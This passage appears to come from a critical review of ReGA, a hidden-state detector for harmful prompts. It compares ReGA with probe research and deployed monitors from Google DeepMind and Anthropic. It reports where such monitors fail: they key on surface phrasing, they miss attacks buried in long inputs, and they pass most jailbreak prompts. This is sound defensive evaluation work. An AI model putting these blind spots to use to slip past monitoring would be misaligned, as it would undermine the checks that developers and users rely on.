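The strongest reason to want those comparisons comes from *False Sense of Security*, by Wang and colleagues, which argues that classifiers of hidden states mostly learn surface patterns. Zeming Wei, ReGA's first author, is also a joint first author of that paper. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions. The classifiers were right about 99% of the time on held-out text from the same sources, but they caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, which were not in their training data. The drop was similar with hidden states from the middle layer, which ReGA uses.

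Wang and colleagues next looked for the cause. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was almost as accurate on held-out text as the classifiers of hidden states. The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still labelled between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers also raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of the prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

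ReGA catches 81% of HarmBench without training on any of it, so it does not fail as badly as the classifiers in *False Sense of Security*. But ReGA learns from AdvBench, which, like HarmBench, consists largely of direct commands, whereas those classifiers had to transfer from one style of request to another. The neural classifier in ReGA's comparison also learned from AdvBench, and it caught 56% of HarmBench, more than any that Wang and colleagues trained. Some of ReGA's success on HarmBench therefore probably comes from its choice of training data.

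Wang and colleagues used PCA to plot the hidden states of three models and found that harmful requests and their harmless rewrites clustered together. ReGA also applies PCA to hidden states, and it gives every text in a cluster the same state score. If the overlap persists in the eight directions that ReGA keeps, its state score can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one with the same structure. The transition score might still distinguish them, but nobody has reported testing this. *False Sense of Security* lists ReGA among existing guard models without evaluating it, and the published ReGA paper cites *False Sense of Security* only as evidence that safety representations exist.

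Later work supports the view that tests like ReGA's are too easy. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026; not the Wu and Wei who worked on ReGA) reports that on many public safety datasets, a classifier can predict the label from the words alone. On some of these, 32 labelled examples are enough for a nearly perfect AUROC. The paper also introduces harder datasets, built from pairs of texts that differ only in the part that determines the label. For example, one text asks which printer produces passable twenty-pound notes at home, and the other asks which produces passable stage money.

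On such data, classifiers need far more examples. When the task was to judge whether statements are true, Wu and Wei found that a model with 0.5 billion parameters needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, while one with 72 billion needed 240. They also found that larger models did consistently better. ReGA's evaluation shows no such improvement, perhaps because AUROCs of 0.98 and above leave little room for it. Judging truth is a different task from detecting harm, but testing ReGA on pairs of this kind would show whether it responds to harm or to phrasing.

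### Detectors and deployed systems in 2026

SIREN, the detector that Jiao and colleagues introduced in April 2026, starts from the same idea as ReGA but uses labels throughout. It trains a linear probe on every layer and keeps the individual numbers in the hidden states that the probes rely on most. A small neural network then combines these numbers, with more weight given to layers whose probes did well. The researchers trained SIREN on seven safety datasets and compared it with guard models fine-tuned from the same base models. SIREN's average F1 score, which balances missed detections against false alarms, was between 85.6 and 86.7 out of 100, compared with between 70.7 and 83.4 for the guard models.

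The comparison favours SIREN somewhat, because it was trained on examples from the seven datasets it was tested on, while the guard models came with their own definitions of harm. SIREN still beat the guard models on a benchmark it had not trained on, made up of models' written reasoning. The larger Qwen guard model did better than SIREN on two of the seven datasets.

These scores aren't comparable with ReGA's, because the benchmarks and metrics differ. However, the SIREN paper tests linear probes, which ReGA's evaluation lacks. On one 4-billion-parameter model, the best single-layer probe reached an F1 score of about 79, within 4 points of the guard models, and combining layers added about 8 points. The best layers were in the middle, which supports ReGA's choice of layer, but the gain from combining layers suggests that using only one reduces accuracy. A linear probe is also simpler than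 ReGA's abstract model, so ReGA would have to outperform one to justify its added complexity on accuracy alone.

AI companies now use linear probes and similar classifiers in deployed systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on the probes that monitor Gemini for requests to help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was inputs unlike the training data. A basic linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks placed in very long ones. The design Google DeepMind selected, which takes the highest score across short windows of text, missed 3%. ReGA scores only the last three states of an input, and Wei and colleagues don't report testing it on long inputs.

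Kramár and colleagues also tested their selected probe on harmless questions about cybersecurity, a kind of test that ReGA's evaluation leaves out. The probe raised false alarms on 6.7% of these questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. A false alarm rate measured on everyday chats, like ReGA's, can therefore be far too low for people whose legitimate work sounds dangerous. The basic linear probe missed 70% of a set of known jailbreak prompts, close to ReGA's average of 65% on a different set. The selected probe missed only 2.4% of the same known prompts, although its training data contained no jailbreak prompts, so detectors that read hidden states don't have to miss most of them. But it still missed 42% of newly generated ones.

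Both Google DeepMind and Anthropic found that probes, which need little computation, work best when combined with a language model that checks doubtful cases. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic and needed about one fortieth of the computation of an earlier version. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, nobody found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower target than ReGA's.

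On its own, ReGA would flag 2% to 3% of ordinary chats, at least 40 times the rate at which Anthropic's system flags traffic. That rate would be acceptable in a first stage, because a second classifier would clear most of the false alarms. But a first stage must miss few harmful inputs, because nothing checks the inputs it passes. At its two published thresholds, ReGA passes most jailbreak prompts.

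A search in December 2026 found no independent replication of ReGA's results and no later system that uses it. The code is public, so other researchers could run it on XSTest or on matched pairs without rebuilding it.
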